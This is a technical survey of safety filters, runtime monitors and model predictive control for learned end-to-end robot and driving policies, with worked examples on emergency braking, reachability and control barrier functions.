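# Safety filters and failure prediction for learned end-to-end control policies

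## Learned controllers, how they fail, and where a safeguard can act

An end-to-end control policy is a neural network that maps raw sensor readings, usually camera images, directly to the motions of a robot or vehicle. The older approach chains together separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control, each with its own specification and tests. An end-to-end policy replaces most of that chain with one learned function. The idea predates modern deep learning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, and to PilotNet, which learned from human driving and steered a car on real roads.

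Robot arms now fold clothes and make coffee in the same way, but not dependably. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that the most capable policies for arms cover a small fraction of the behaviours that general use would require and are much less reliable than humans. A change in the lighting, an object's position or the wording of an instruction can make them fail, and nobody can tell from the network's weights which changes will. Engineers therefore supplement the policy with a filter that corrects unsafe actions, an optimising controller that enforces constraints, or a monitor that warns when the policy is about to fail.

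### The control loop and what fills it

Control theory describes a robot and its surroundings by a *state* $x$: joint angles and speeds, the position of the cup, the position of the person beside the table. At each tick of the control clock the controller sends an *action* $u$, such as a motor torque or a steering angle, and the *dynamics* $f$ determine the next state. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write this as

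$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, u_k, d_k),$$

where $d$ collects whatever the model leaves uncertain (wind, worn motors, sensor noise) and $y$ is the *observation*, the readings that the sensors deliver. The loop is closed because each action changes the state from which the next observation comes. An end-to-end policy receives only $y$. No list of obstacles and speeds exists anywhere in its input, which will matter for every safeguard that needs one.

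Most such policies come from *imitation learning*. An expert drives the car or steers the arm by remote control while a recorder stores the sensor readings and the expert's actions. Training then adjusts the network to reproduce those actions from the readings. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised-learning data set.

A network that outputs a single best guess runs into trouble when demonstrations differ. If half of them take the gripper to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the average goes through the bottle. A *generative policy* avoids this by sampling from a learned distribution of actions. In flow matching, one common method, the policy starts from random numbers $A^0$ and moves them in a few steps along a learned velocity field $v_\theta$ until they form a plausible motion. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running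 such models, gives the step as

$$A^{j+1} = A^j + (\tau_{j+1} - \tau_j)\, v_\theta(A^j, \tau_j, C, s),$$

with $C$ an encoding of the observation, $s$ the robot's own state and $\tau$ a schedule for the generation, unrelated to physical time. Diffusion policies also begin with noise and remove it step by step. Since the start is random, two queries on the same image can produce different motions, and neither need be wrong.

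A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large policy that takes images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers build one by adapting a network that already relates images to text. Some attach a separate flow-matching or diffusion module to generate the actions, as *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes. VLAs and other generative policies commonly predict $H$ future actions at once, called an *action chunk*. The robot executes the first $S$ of these actions before the policy receives a new observation. During those $S$ steps the robot runs open loop, meaning that no new image influences its motion.

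In *SentryVLA* (2026), for example, a VLA named π0 controls a robot arm. It outputs seven numbers per step: three for the gripper's translation, three for its rotation and one to open or close it. Conventional control software converts these into joint movements. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) notes that other robots take joint targets or absolute poses instead. In *SentryVLA*'s action-selection experiments, π0 samples ten candidate chunks for each observation, a rule picks one, and the arm executes only that chunk's first action before the next query, so $S = 1$.

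In driving, the inputs may be camera images, lidar, the car's own speed, a map and a route command. The command is necessary because the view at a junction is the same whether the route goes left or right. The output may be steering and throttle, or a sequence of waypoints that a separate controller follows. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end even if it identifies lanes and objects first, as long as training couples those intermediate results to the final driving plan.

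### Why imitation fails in closed loop

If a car driven by a policy cloned from a human driver drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, its camera records an image that is rare in the training data, because the human drove carefully. The network is less accurate on such images, so the car drifts further and the next image is even less like the training data. Inputs unlike the training data are called *out of distribution*, and the growth of error along a run is called *compounding error*.

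*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learned policy can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε on the states the expert visits, a run lasts $T$ steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Roughly, this is because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, with probability at most ε at each, and all the remaining steps may then go wrong too. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the excess would be at most εT. For ε = 0.001 and $T$ = 100, which is ten seconds of control at ten commands a second, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1. At $T$ = 1,000, the quadratic bound reaches 1,000, which is the largest total penalty possible, so it no longer rules anything out.

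These are worst cases, but the quadratic growth does occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. With the same ε and $T$, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, some 47 times the linear figure.

Which regime applies depends on how much one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run. If that amount is $u$, the bound is $uT\varepsilon$. A car slightly off centre has a small $u$ because a competent driver can correct its position within a few steps, while dropping a cup has a large $u$ because the cup stays on the floor. The linear bound also measures $\varepsilon$ on the states that the learned policy reaches, which demonstrations alone do not cover. To address this, Ross and colleagues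 propose DAgger (dataset aggregation), which runs the learned policy, has an expert label the states it reached with the right actions, and retrains on all the data collected so far. This requires an expert who is available to label those states, which is hard to arrange for a robot in a stranger's kitchen.

The analysis so far counts an action as a mistake unless it matches the expert's, but a continuous action such as a steering angle never matches exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In their problems, the learner has too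 little data to tell which of two possible systems it is controlling, and it cannot imitate the expert well while keeping both systems stable. In a simulation of such a system, sending no command eventually worked better than every learned policy.

The strongest form of the theorem covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time with at most a fixed amount of noise. It does not cover diffusion policies or action chunks. In the same simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why chunks help. If the system settles on its own, a long enough stretch without feedback gives errors time to fade before they can influence the next decision. Robot arms often do settle,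 because a fast low-level controller tracks each commanded position. For systems that do not, chunking is not enough, but adding noise to the expert's actions during recording is enough, because the data then contain recoveries. The drawback of chunking is that if a hand enters the workspace partway through a chunk, the motion does not respond until the next query.

Compounding error also distorts testing. A common score for driving policies compares the policy's predicted trajectory with the human driver's path in a recorded log. Guan and colleagues point out that such open-loop scores often fail to measure recovery from the policy's own mistakes. The car in the log stays on the human's path whatever the policy predicts, so the policy never has to correct an earlier error.

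### Breaking a constraint and failing the task

A *constraint violation* is entry into a state that the designers have forbidden, such as contact between the arm and a person. Hsu and colleagues call the set of these states the *failure set* and require the system to stay out of it at all times. A *task failure* is a run that ends without reaching its goal. An arm that drops a cup onto an empty table fails its task without violating a constraint, while an arm that hits someone's shoulder but still delivers the cup violates a constraint and completes its task.

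Driving also has both kinds of failure. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype cars that could not find a gap in moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead, which hurt nobody but led to the wrong destination. A car that clips a cyclist and arrives on time has completed its route but failed on safety. At the extreme, a robot that never moves avoids causing collisions but is useless.

Designers decide which task failures also count as safety violations. If a cup holds acid, dropping it belongs among the forbidden states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) includes mission failure among the unacceptable losses in its definition of safety, but for the mathematics it narrows safety to inequalities on the state, such as two aircraft staying at least 30 metres apart. A monitor can check such an inequality at every instant. Whether a shirt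 is folded usually becomes clear only late in the run, and few engineers could write that condition as a formula over joint angles.

Failures also differ in how quickly they must be caught. Agia separates erratic behaviour, which may end in a collision and needs a fast alarm, from stalling or drifting without progress, for which a slower check is enough. A safeguard against one kind of failure may be useless against the other. For example, a car can pass every collision check and still be unable to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime checks for vehicles mostly concern collisions, road boundaries and whether single manoeuvres are feasible. It tests instead whether a command leaves the mission achievable, with its checkpoints still reachable on the remaining budget.

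### Nominal policy, monitor, fallback

Many safeguards combine a *nominal policy* that proposes actions, a monitor that checks them, and a *fallback policy* that takes over when the check fails, for example by braking to a stop. This arrangement descends from the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted factories to be able to install new control software while the plant was running, even if the software contained errors. Each subsystem could have a trusted safety unit through which the new software had to communicate with everything else. They separated safety specifications, which exclude states that cause damage or injury, from performance specifications such as response time. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience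 members inserted bugs of their choice into its controller, and the pendulum's control did not get worse.

The checking rule is deliberately lenient because in many control problems nobody can tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it may be possible to tell whether the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. Sha's design in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* therefore rejects a command only if it might lead to instability. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the 747's decades-old control laws. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system that retains the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another. Current versions, such as the one in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe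 Regions of Attraction* (2026), also return control to the complex controller once the system has recovered.

The nominal controller can be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need a model of the pilot's behavior. This is the main attraction for learned policies, because engineers verify the monitor and the fallback and do not have to repeat that work each time someone retrains the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the nominal controller.

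Two assumptions in the design by Sha and colleagues fit an end-to-end policy badly. The first is that the controllers can observe the state of the plant. When a policy works from images, it may be the only component that can interpret the scene. The second is that a safe fallback exists. A car can usually brake, but a robot arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil above someone's hand is not obviously safe, and stopping also leaves the task unfinished.

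### On the action, in the optimisation, on the decision to continue

Some safeguards act **on the action**. A *safety filter* passes the nominal policy's action when it is safe and otherwise changes it, either by switching to the fallback, as Simplex does, or by making the smallest correction that makes it safe. "Safe" has to account for the future. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Filters therefore work with a *safe set*, the states from which some available control keeps the system out of forbidden states forever. A *control barrier function* is non-negative on such a set and limits how fast the system may approach the set's boundary.

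Others act **in the optimisation that produces the action**. *Model predictive control* (MPC) repeatedly optimises a short future trajectory under constraints and executes its first step. A learned network may supply the goal or the cost function, but the optimiser computes the command sent to the motors. A *predictive safety filter* uses the same kind of optimisation to check an action that has already been proposed. It finds the closest action to the proposed one from which a safe backup trajectory still exists. Both methods need a model of the dynamics. When nobody can write down the equations, a *world model* may replace them. This is a network that predicts future observations, or compressed versions of them, from past observations and planned actions.

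The last place a safeguard can act is **the decision to continue**. A *runtime monitor* or *failure detector* scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In Agia's formulation, it uses only the history so far to predict whether the policy will fail if it carries on to the end. A person or another system must then respond to the alarm by stopping the robot, calling an operator or, as in *Backtrack*, starting a recovery controller. The threshold usually comes from past runs. One way to set it is *conformal prediction*, which bounds the error rate on new runs provided that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

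*Failure onset* is the first moment at which the mistake is apparent or a human operator would take over. A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm. Its *early true-positive rate* is the share of failed runs in which it raises an alarm at or before failure onset. Many evaluations, including Agia's, instead count an alarm at any point in a failed run as a successful detection, even if it comes after the failure.

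## Safety filters when the dynamics are known

The theory of safety filters is strongest when the equations of motion are known and the filter receives the full state at every control step. Filters for end-to-end policies have only images, but they still take their definitions, and any guarantees they have, from this simpler case.

### Why forbidding collisions is not enough

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². A filter that blocks only commands that would cause contact within the next tenth of a second doesn't intervene until the car is one metre from the obstacle. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s even with its brakes fully on.

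That filter protects only the *constraint set*, which is every state outside the failure set. Hsu and colleagues point out that this set usually includes states from which a crash is already unavoidable.

What a filter can defend is a *control invariant* set, a set Ω such that from every state in it, some available action keeps the next state in it too. If a disturbance $w$ also acts on the system (the letter $d$ will stand for distance from now on), the action must work for every value that $w$ can take:

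$$\text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ there is a } u \in U \text{ with } f(x,u,w) \in \Omega \text{ for all } w \in W.$$

A safe set Ω is a control invariant set that contains no failure states. From any state in Ω, some control input keeps the system in Ω at the next time step, so the system can stay there indefinitely. A filter therefore needs to check only one step ahead instead of an infinite future.

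Some safe sets are easy to find. For example, a parked robot in a static room can stay parked, so the collision-free states at rest form a safe set. Engineers look for large safe sets because they leave the robot freer to work. The largest, the *maximal safe set*, contains every state from which the system can still stay safe. Engineers can also get a safe set from a trusted controller that returns the system to an equilibrium. The region from which the controller succeeds is a safe set if it contains no failure states and the controller keeps the system inside it. Simplex-style designs with a stability envelope use such regions.

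Every filter of this kind depends on a fallback, and a general theorem by Hsu and colleagues shows why. Their monitor follows the Simplex rule, approving an action only if a known fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, and the filter applies only approved actions. If the fallback can keep the system safe at the start, it can still do so after the first action and, by induction, after every later one. This holds for every nominal policy, including one that outputs random numbers. The fallback may never run, because the filter only has to preserve the option of using it.

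### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the maximal safe set directly. It treats safety as a game between a controller that steers the system away from the failure set and a disturbance that pushes the system toward it. Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed how to replace the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with the question of how close the pursuer gets. This distance is easier to compute because it varies gradually with the state.

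The computation starts from a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative exactly in the failure states. For the car, $g$ can be the distance $d$ to the obstacle. A program then works backwards from a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$V_H(x) = g(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u \in U}\ \min_{w \in W}\ V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}.$$

The inner minimum finds the worst disturbance for each action, the maximum finds the action whose worst case is best, and the outer minimum keeps the smallest margin along the trajectory. As the horizon grows, the result usually stops changing after finitely many steps. The limit $V(x)$, called the *value function*, is the smallest margin the system will ever have starting from $x$, under the best control and the worst disturbances. The maximal safe set is the set of states with $V(x) \ge 0$.

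For the car at 10 m/s and 15 metres from the obstacle, with no disturbance, the steps are short enough to do by hand. With no time to look ahead, the margin is 15 metres. After one second of full braking the car has covered 7.5 metres and slowed to 5 m/s, so the margin over a one-second horizon is 7.5 metres. After two seconds it has stopped, 5 metres from the obstacle. Longer horizons change nothing, so $V = 5$. For any speed and distance the same reasoning gives

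$$V = h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $a$ is the maximum braking. This is the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the road might be slippery and the brakes might deliver as little as 4 m/s², the disturbance picks 4, and the value at the same state falls to 2.5 metres.

The value function also defines the filter. If the nominal action leads to a state with non-negative value under every disturbance, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action that maximises the worst-case value. Engineers call this filter *least restrictive* because it overrides only actions that could take the system out of the maximal safe set at the next step. If the nominal policy never brakes, the filter lets the car coast for 5 metres, until $h = 0$ at 10 metres from the obstacle. It then brakes at the full 5 m/s² for two seconds, and the car stops exactly at the obstacle.

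That is undesirable in traffic, so engineers can have the filter switch at $V = \varepsilon$ instead of zero, which also leaves room for numerical error in $V$. With ε = 1 metre, the car starts to brake at 11 metres and stops 1 metre short.

Abrupt switching can also cause *chattering*, in which control passes rapidly back and forth between the nominal policy and the fallback. This happens when the nominal policy keeps pushing towards the boundary of the safe set and the fallback keeps moving the state back inside. Chattering wears out actuators and makes motion erratic. A common remedy is to keep the fallback on for a minimum time whenever it starts. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) notes that longer activations reduce chattering but leave the nominal policy less control.

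### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the abrupt switch by starting to correct earlier. It builds on a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Suppose that $h$ is a smooth function whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary $h = 0$. A system that starts where $h \ge 0$ stays there if and only if $h$ is not decreasing at any point of that boundary. The switching filter applies this condition only at the boundary. A barrier function extends it to the interior by limiting how fast $h$ may fall:

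$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all at $h = 0$. If the condition always holds, $h$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$ after time $t$, and this bound never reaches zero. The general definition allows other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\gamma h$. $h$ is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the condition.

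The filter then looks for the admissible action nearest to the nominal one. For many machines the motion has the form $\dot x = F(x) + G(x)u$, so the action enters linearly. The filter solves

$$\min_{u \in U}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(F(x) + G(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which ordinary onboard computers solve quickly. The barrier condition divides the space of actions in two with a flat boundary. The filter leaves the nominal action unchanged if it lies on the permitted side and otherwise moves it to the nearest permitted point.

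For the car, let $u$ be the braking in m/s². Distance shrinks at the rate $v$ and speed at the rate $u$, so

$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v}{a}\,u, \qquad \text{and the condition becomes} \qquad u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right).$$

Full braking gives $\dot h = 0$, which satisfies the condition wherever $h \ge 0$, so this $h$ is a valid barrier function. With $v$ = 10 m/s, $a$ = 5 m/s² and $d$ = 15 m, $h$ is 5 metres, and with γ = 1/s the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The switching rule allows it to coast in the same state. If the nominal policy never brakes, the barrier filter's braking rises from 2.5 m/s² to a peak of about 3.9 m/s² after 1.8 seconds, below the 5 m/s² maximum, and then falls as the car slowly approaches the obstacle without quite reaching it.

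The constant γ sets how early the filter acts. At 10 m/s, a filter with γ = 1/s begins to brake at 20 metres and one with γ = 2/s at 15 metres. As γ grows, the filter's behaviour approaches that of the switching rule. A digital controller that acts every $\Delta t$ seconds also needs γ below 1/Δt, or $h$ could fall below zero between updates. Hess and colleagues simulated the same kind of car starting at 8 metres and 6 m/s, with γ = 2/s. Their barrier filter also braked earlier and more smoothly than their switching filter, and neither car entered the failure set.

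In this example the barrier function and the value function coincide, which is unusual, so both filters protect the maximal safe set. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum that had to stay nearly upright. The nominal controller applied full torque for six seconds, reversing direction every two seconds. The simplest filter switched to a stabilising controller at the edge of a small safe set derived from a linear approximation. It kept the pendulum within its limits, but the torque chattered. The reachability filter had a larger safe set and intervened less. The barrier filter eliminated the chattering, but its safe set was notably smaller than the reachability filter's.

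Wabersich and colleagues also computed an ideal filter with access to every future command. It overrode the commands only for the first 1.8 seconds, which put the pendulum in a state from which it could safely follow all the later ones. The real filters were much more similar to one another than to this ideal. A barrier filter makes the smallest correction to the current action, which can lead to larger corrections later.

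### A two-metre error in the distance

The calculations so far assumed that the filter receives the exact distance. Suppose instead that the perception system always overestimates it by 2 metres. At a true distance of 15 metres, the filter receives 17 and computes $h$ = 7 metres. With γ = 1/s, the barrier condition now requires braking of 1.5 m/s² instead of 2.5.

The switching rule applies full braking only when the measured distance falls to 10 metres. The true distance is then 8 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The barrier filter brakes earlier, which lowers the impact speed to about 3.4 m/s. In both runs the computed $h$ is never negative before impact, so neither filter's calculations would reveal the error.

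If engineers know that the error is at most 2 metres in either direction, they can subtract 2 metres from every measurement. The car then stops in time even with the worst overestimate. With a perfect measurement it stops 2 metres early, and if the sensor underestimates by 2 metres, it stops 4 metres early. Stopping a few metres early rarely matters on an open road. A robot arm with the same margins could never pick anything up, because it has to approach objects to within millimetres.

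### What the guarantee covers

The filter formally guarantees that a system that starts in the safe set never enters the failure set, whatever the nominal policy commands. This guarantee holds if the model of the dynamics is correct, disturbances stay within their assumed bounds, the filter receives the true state, and the failure set contains everything the system must avoid.

The overestimated distance violated the premise about the state. An error in the dynamics can be just as harmful. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and the filter assumes 5, the switching rule starts to brake 10 metres from the obstacle when the car needs 12.5, and the car again hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. An incomplete failure set can be worse. If the set contains a wall but not a cyclist three metres in front of it, the same rule brakes to stop at the wall, and the car hits the cyclist at about 5.5 m/s.

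The guarantee is still meaningful. Hsu and colleagues read it as a statement of the conditions under which a particular kind of failure cannot happen, and they reject the common objection that such guarantees promise absolute safety. Those conditions form part of the system's *operational design domain*, the range of roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which engineers designed it. An engineer might specify a maximum crosswind and prove that no wind up to that strength can push the car out of its lane, but the proof would not cover stronger winds.

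Hess and colleagues connect this to industrial safety standards, which ask developers to show that risk is acceptably low. They express the rate of severe harm as a product of four factors:

$$R_{\text{hazard}} \times P(\text{critical event} \mid \text{hazard}) \times P(\text{no control} \mid \text{critical event}) \times P(\text{severe harm} \mid \text{no control}).$$

The first factor is how often hazardous behaviour occurs. A filter acts on the third, the probability that the system cannot control a critical event. That probability falls to zero if engineers know the relevant sets fully, the sensors measure the state accurately and a certified safe set exists. In practice, sensors are noisy, other vehicles block the view and the safe set depends on estimates, so Hess and colleagues conclude that a filter can only reduce the probability. They also expect filters to save some testing, but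 nobody has yet measured how much. Certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller that the filter supervises.

### How the cost grows with the number of state variables

The usual way to compute a value function is to evaluate it on a grid of states. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points, and the computation took about a minute on a standard laptop. Each further variable multiplies the number of points. At 100 points per variable, a system with six variables needs a trillion points. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the standard method at six continuous state variables.

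For some systems, engineers can compute the safe set faster by splitting the dynamics into smaller parts, starting from an earlier solution or refining the grid only where necessary. Wabersich and colleagues report that a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables used all three methods to update its safe set while flying, with each update taking 206.6 seconds on average. Such updates can account for a slow change in the wind, but they are far too slow to respond to a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

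Once engineers have a valid barrier function $h$, solving the quadratic program takes little computation, even for complex machines. Wabersich and colleagues describe a racing drone that flew at 100 km/h with all of the filter's sensing and computation on board. The hard part is finding $h$, especially when the actuators are limited. Sum-of-squares programming automatically searches for polynomial barrier functions, but it typically needs polynomial dynamics in which the action enters linearly. Hand-built functions work for particular machines and are usually conservative. A smooth value function from reachability is itself a valid barrier function and combines the largest safe set with gradual correction, but engineers have to compute it first.

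Neural networks can approximate value functions or barrier functions in far more dimensions. However, an approximation may be wrong anywhere, and Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter that uses such a network as its monitor has no guarantee. One answer is to use the learned controller only as a fallback and verify it at run time. Before the filter passes an action, it simulates the fallback from the resulting state under all disturbances within the bounds and checks that every possible trajectory ends in a known safe set. The simulation then provides the proof of safety, while the network affects how often the filter intervenes. Predictive safety filters optimise a backup trajectory at each tick, so they also avoid storing a large safe set.

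### Relaxing the premises

Like reachability, a robust barrier function allows for the worst case. The filter accepts an action only if $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ holds for every disturbance in a specified set. The guarantee no longer applies if a real disturbance falls outside the set, but a set that is too large may make the filter forbid useful motion altogether. Wabersich and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose first filter overestimated the uncertainty so much that the robot stood still. It moved again only after its designers tuned the filter between runs according to their own preferences.

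Ordinary barrier functions also tolerate some model error. Suppose the error can reduce $\dot h$ by at most $e$, so the true system satisfies only $\dot h \ge -\gamma h - e$. Then $h$ may become negative, but not below $-e/\gamma$. A small model error thus causes at most a small violation, a property called *input-to-state safety*. A Segway robot with an ordinary barrier filter exceeded its tilt limits because the model was inaccurate, but it stayed close to the safe set. With a learned correction added to the model, the robot stayed within the limits.

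This robustness requires enough control authority just outside the safe set. The braking car lacks that authority because, once $h$ is below zero, the condition requires braking harder than 5 m/s², which the brakes cannot do.

Data can also shrink the disturbance set. In one common approach, engineers start with a physical model and learn its errors using Gaussian process regression, which estimates both a function and the uncertainty of the estimate at each point. The filter then guards against all errors within the estimated range. If that range contains the true error at all states at once with probability 0.99, the filter keeps the system safe with probability at least 0.99. Wabersich and colleagues caution that the usual formula for the range covers each state separately with the stated probability, but not necessarily all states at once. Stricter formulas can be too conservative to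 use.

In one experiment, a quadrotor's safe set grew as it gathered data about its vertical motion, until it could follow a path that the original filter had forbidden. The experimenters then switched on a fan near the ground, which produced forces unlike any in the data. A quadrotor that relied on its old model could hit the ground. Adding a check that compared the model's predictions with the actual motion allowed the filter to detect the mismatch and keep the quadrotor away from the fan until it had a new model.

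A system can also meet a 99.9 per cent safety target even if it always fails in some unusual situation, because that situation seldom occurs. Hsu and colleagues therefore consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but problematic for a car.

Some methods do not need the system's equations. In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) train a network to output, for each state, a flat boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, the same kind of constraint that barrier functions and reachability produce. For training data, they sample states from a known safe set, hold random actions for a short time in a simulator or experiment, and label each action by whether the system is still in the set afterwards. In their simulations, the learned filter came close to one designed from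 the true dynamics. It still needs the state as input, and it can permit an unsafe action if the network misclassifies it. A second version learns by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, and does not need a known safe set.

The assumption that the filter knows the state is the hardest to relax. The exact approach replaces the state with the set of all states consistent with the robot's observations so far, and requires safety for all of them. This is intractable in general, but some special cases are simple. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows its own position and moves through a static, unmapped building. The robot treats any space it has not yet observed to be empty as an obstacle, and its filter rejects any action after which it could not stop within the known free space. The robot never collides as long as its perception never marks an occupied place as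 free.

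## Model predictive control as teacher, final layer and filter

Model predictive control (MPC) makes a new plan at every control step, so it does most of its computing while the robot is moving, whereas engineers have to find a value function or a barrier function beforehand. There are four main ways to combine MPC with a learned policy. The network can copy the optimiser or set the cost that it minimises, and the optimiser can check the network's actions at run time or correct them only during training.

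### The optimisation problem

From the current state $x(k)$, MPC solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + \ell_N(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x(k),\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in X_f.$$

The *horizon* $N$ is the number of steps in the plan. The cost $\ell$ describes what the controller should achieve, such as staying near the lane centre without abrupt steering, and $\ell_N$ scores the final state. $X$ is the set of permitted states, and $U$ is the set of actions that the motors or brakes can deliver. The *terminal set* $X_f$ contains the states in which the plan may end.

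Without a terminal set, a controller can satisfy every constraint until a crash is unavoidable. Suppose the same car as before is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres from an obstacle, with brakes that deliver at most 5 m/s². Its controller plans two steps of 0.5 seconds each, and its cost rewards speed. The car coasts for one step, which leaves it 10 metres from the obstacle. From there it can still coast for one step and brake for one step without contact, so it coasts again. At 5 metres, no two-step plan avoids the obstacle, so the optimiser finds no solution. Even if the car brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

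The remedy is to make $X_f$ a control invariant set inside $X$. For the car, the states at rest in front of the obstacle suffice. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) says that such sets are hard and often impossible to compute for nonlinear systems. However, the set can be small. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the example of a region that a simple linear controller keeps invariant, and notes that planning over the horizon then certifies a much larger region.

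### A network that copies the optimiser

MPC with a long horizon is slow to solve, so one use of a network is to approximate its solutions. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving*, trained a small network to copy an MPC planner that looked 30 steps, or 3 seconds, ahead on a two-lane road. The network outputs the car's next five positions, and a second MPC with a five-step horizon tracks them while enforcing the constraints. The slow planner runs in parallel and provides corrective labels when the network's path differs too much from its own. This reduces the labelling work in DAgger, since the planner doesn't have to label every state.

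In simulations of a one-tenth-scale car, the network took at most 6.4 microseconds and the short MPC at most 77 milliseconds, within the control step of 100 milliseconds. The car repeatedly hit the kerb when it tried to overtake with the short MPC alone, but overtook smoothly when the network and the short MPC were combined. However, the short MPC has no terminal set, and its horizon is only half the one second that the car needs to stop from its top speed of 1 m/s. With the first version of the network, trained without the additional labels, the car ran into the kerb on a straight road.

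*Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018) instead keeps the optimiser as a fallback. A network imitates an MPC expert that runs at 40 to 60 Hz with the full state, though the network itself may receive only camera images. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and the expert takes control when that estimate exceeds a threshold.

The uncertainty has two parts. To estimate how much the network lacks relevant training data, Lee and colleagues use *dropout*, which randomly disables some of the network's connections. They run the same image through the network several times with different connections disabled and measure how much the outputs vary. A second output of the network estimates the noise that more data would not remove. Training fits the predicted action $\mu$ and this noise variance $\sigma^2$ together by minimising

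$$\sum_i \frac{\lVert y_i-\mu_i\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i^2,$$

where $y$ is the expert's action. The network can reduce the first term by predicting a large variance where its errors are large, but the second term penalises doing so everywhere.

Lee and colleagues learn the threshold, which earlier work had set by hand, using the *cross-entropy method*. This method draws candidate thresholds from a normal distribution, tries each one in a run with a disturbance, and refits the distribution to the candidates with the highest rewards. The reward is one point for every time step under the network's control, plus a bonus equal to the length of the run if the task succeeds. The best threshold is therefore the highest one that still leaves the expert enough time to recover. If the reward counted only success, the best threshold would be zero, because the expert nearly always does better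 than the network.

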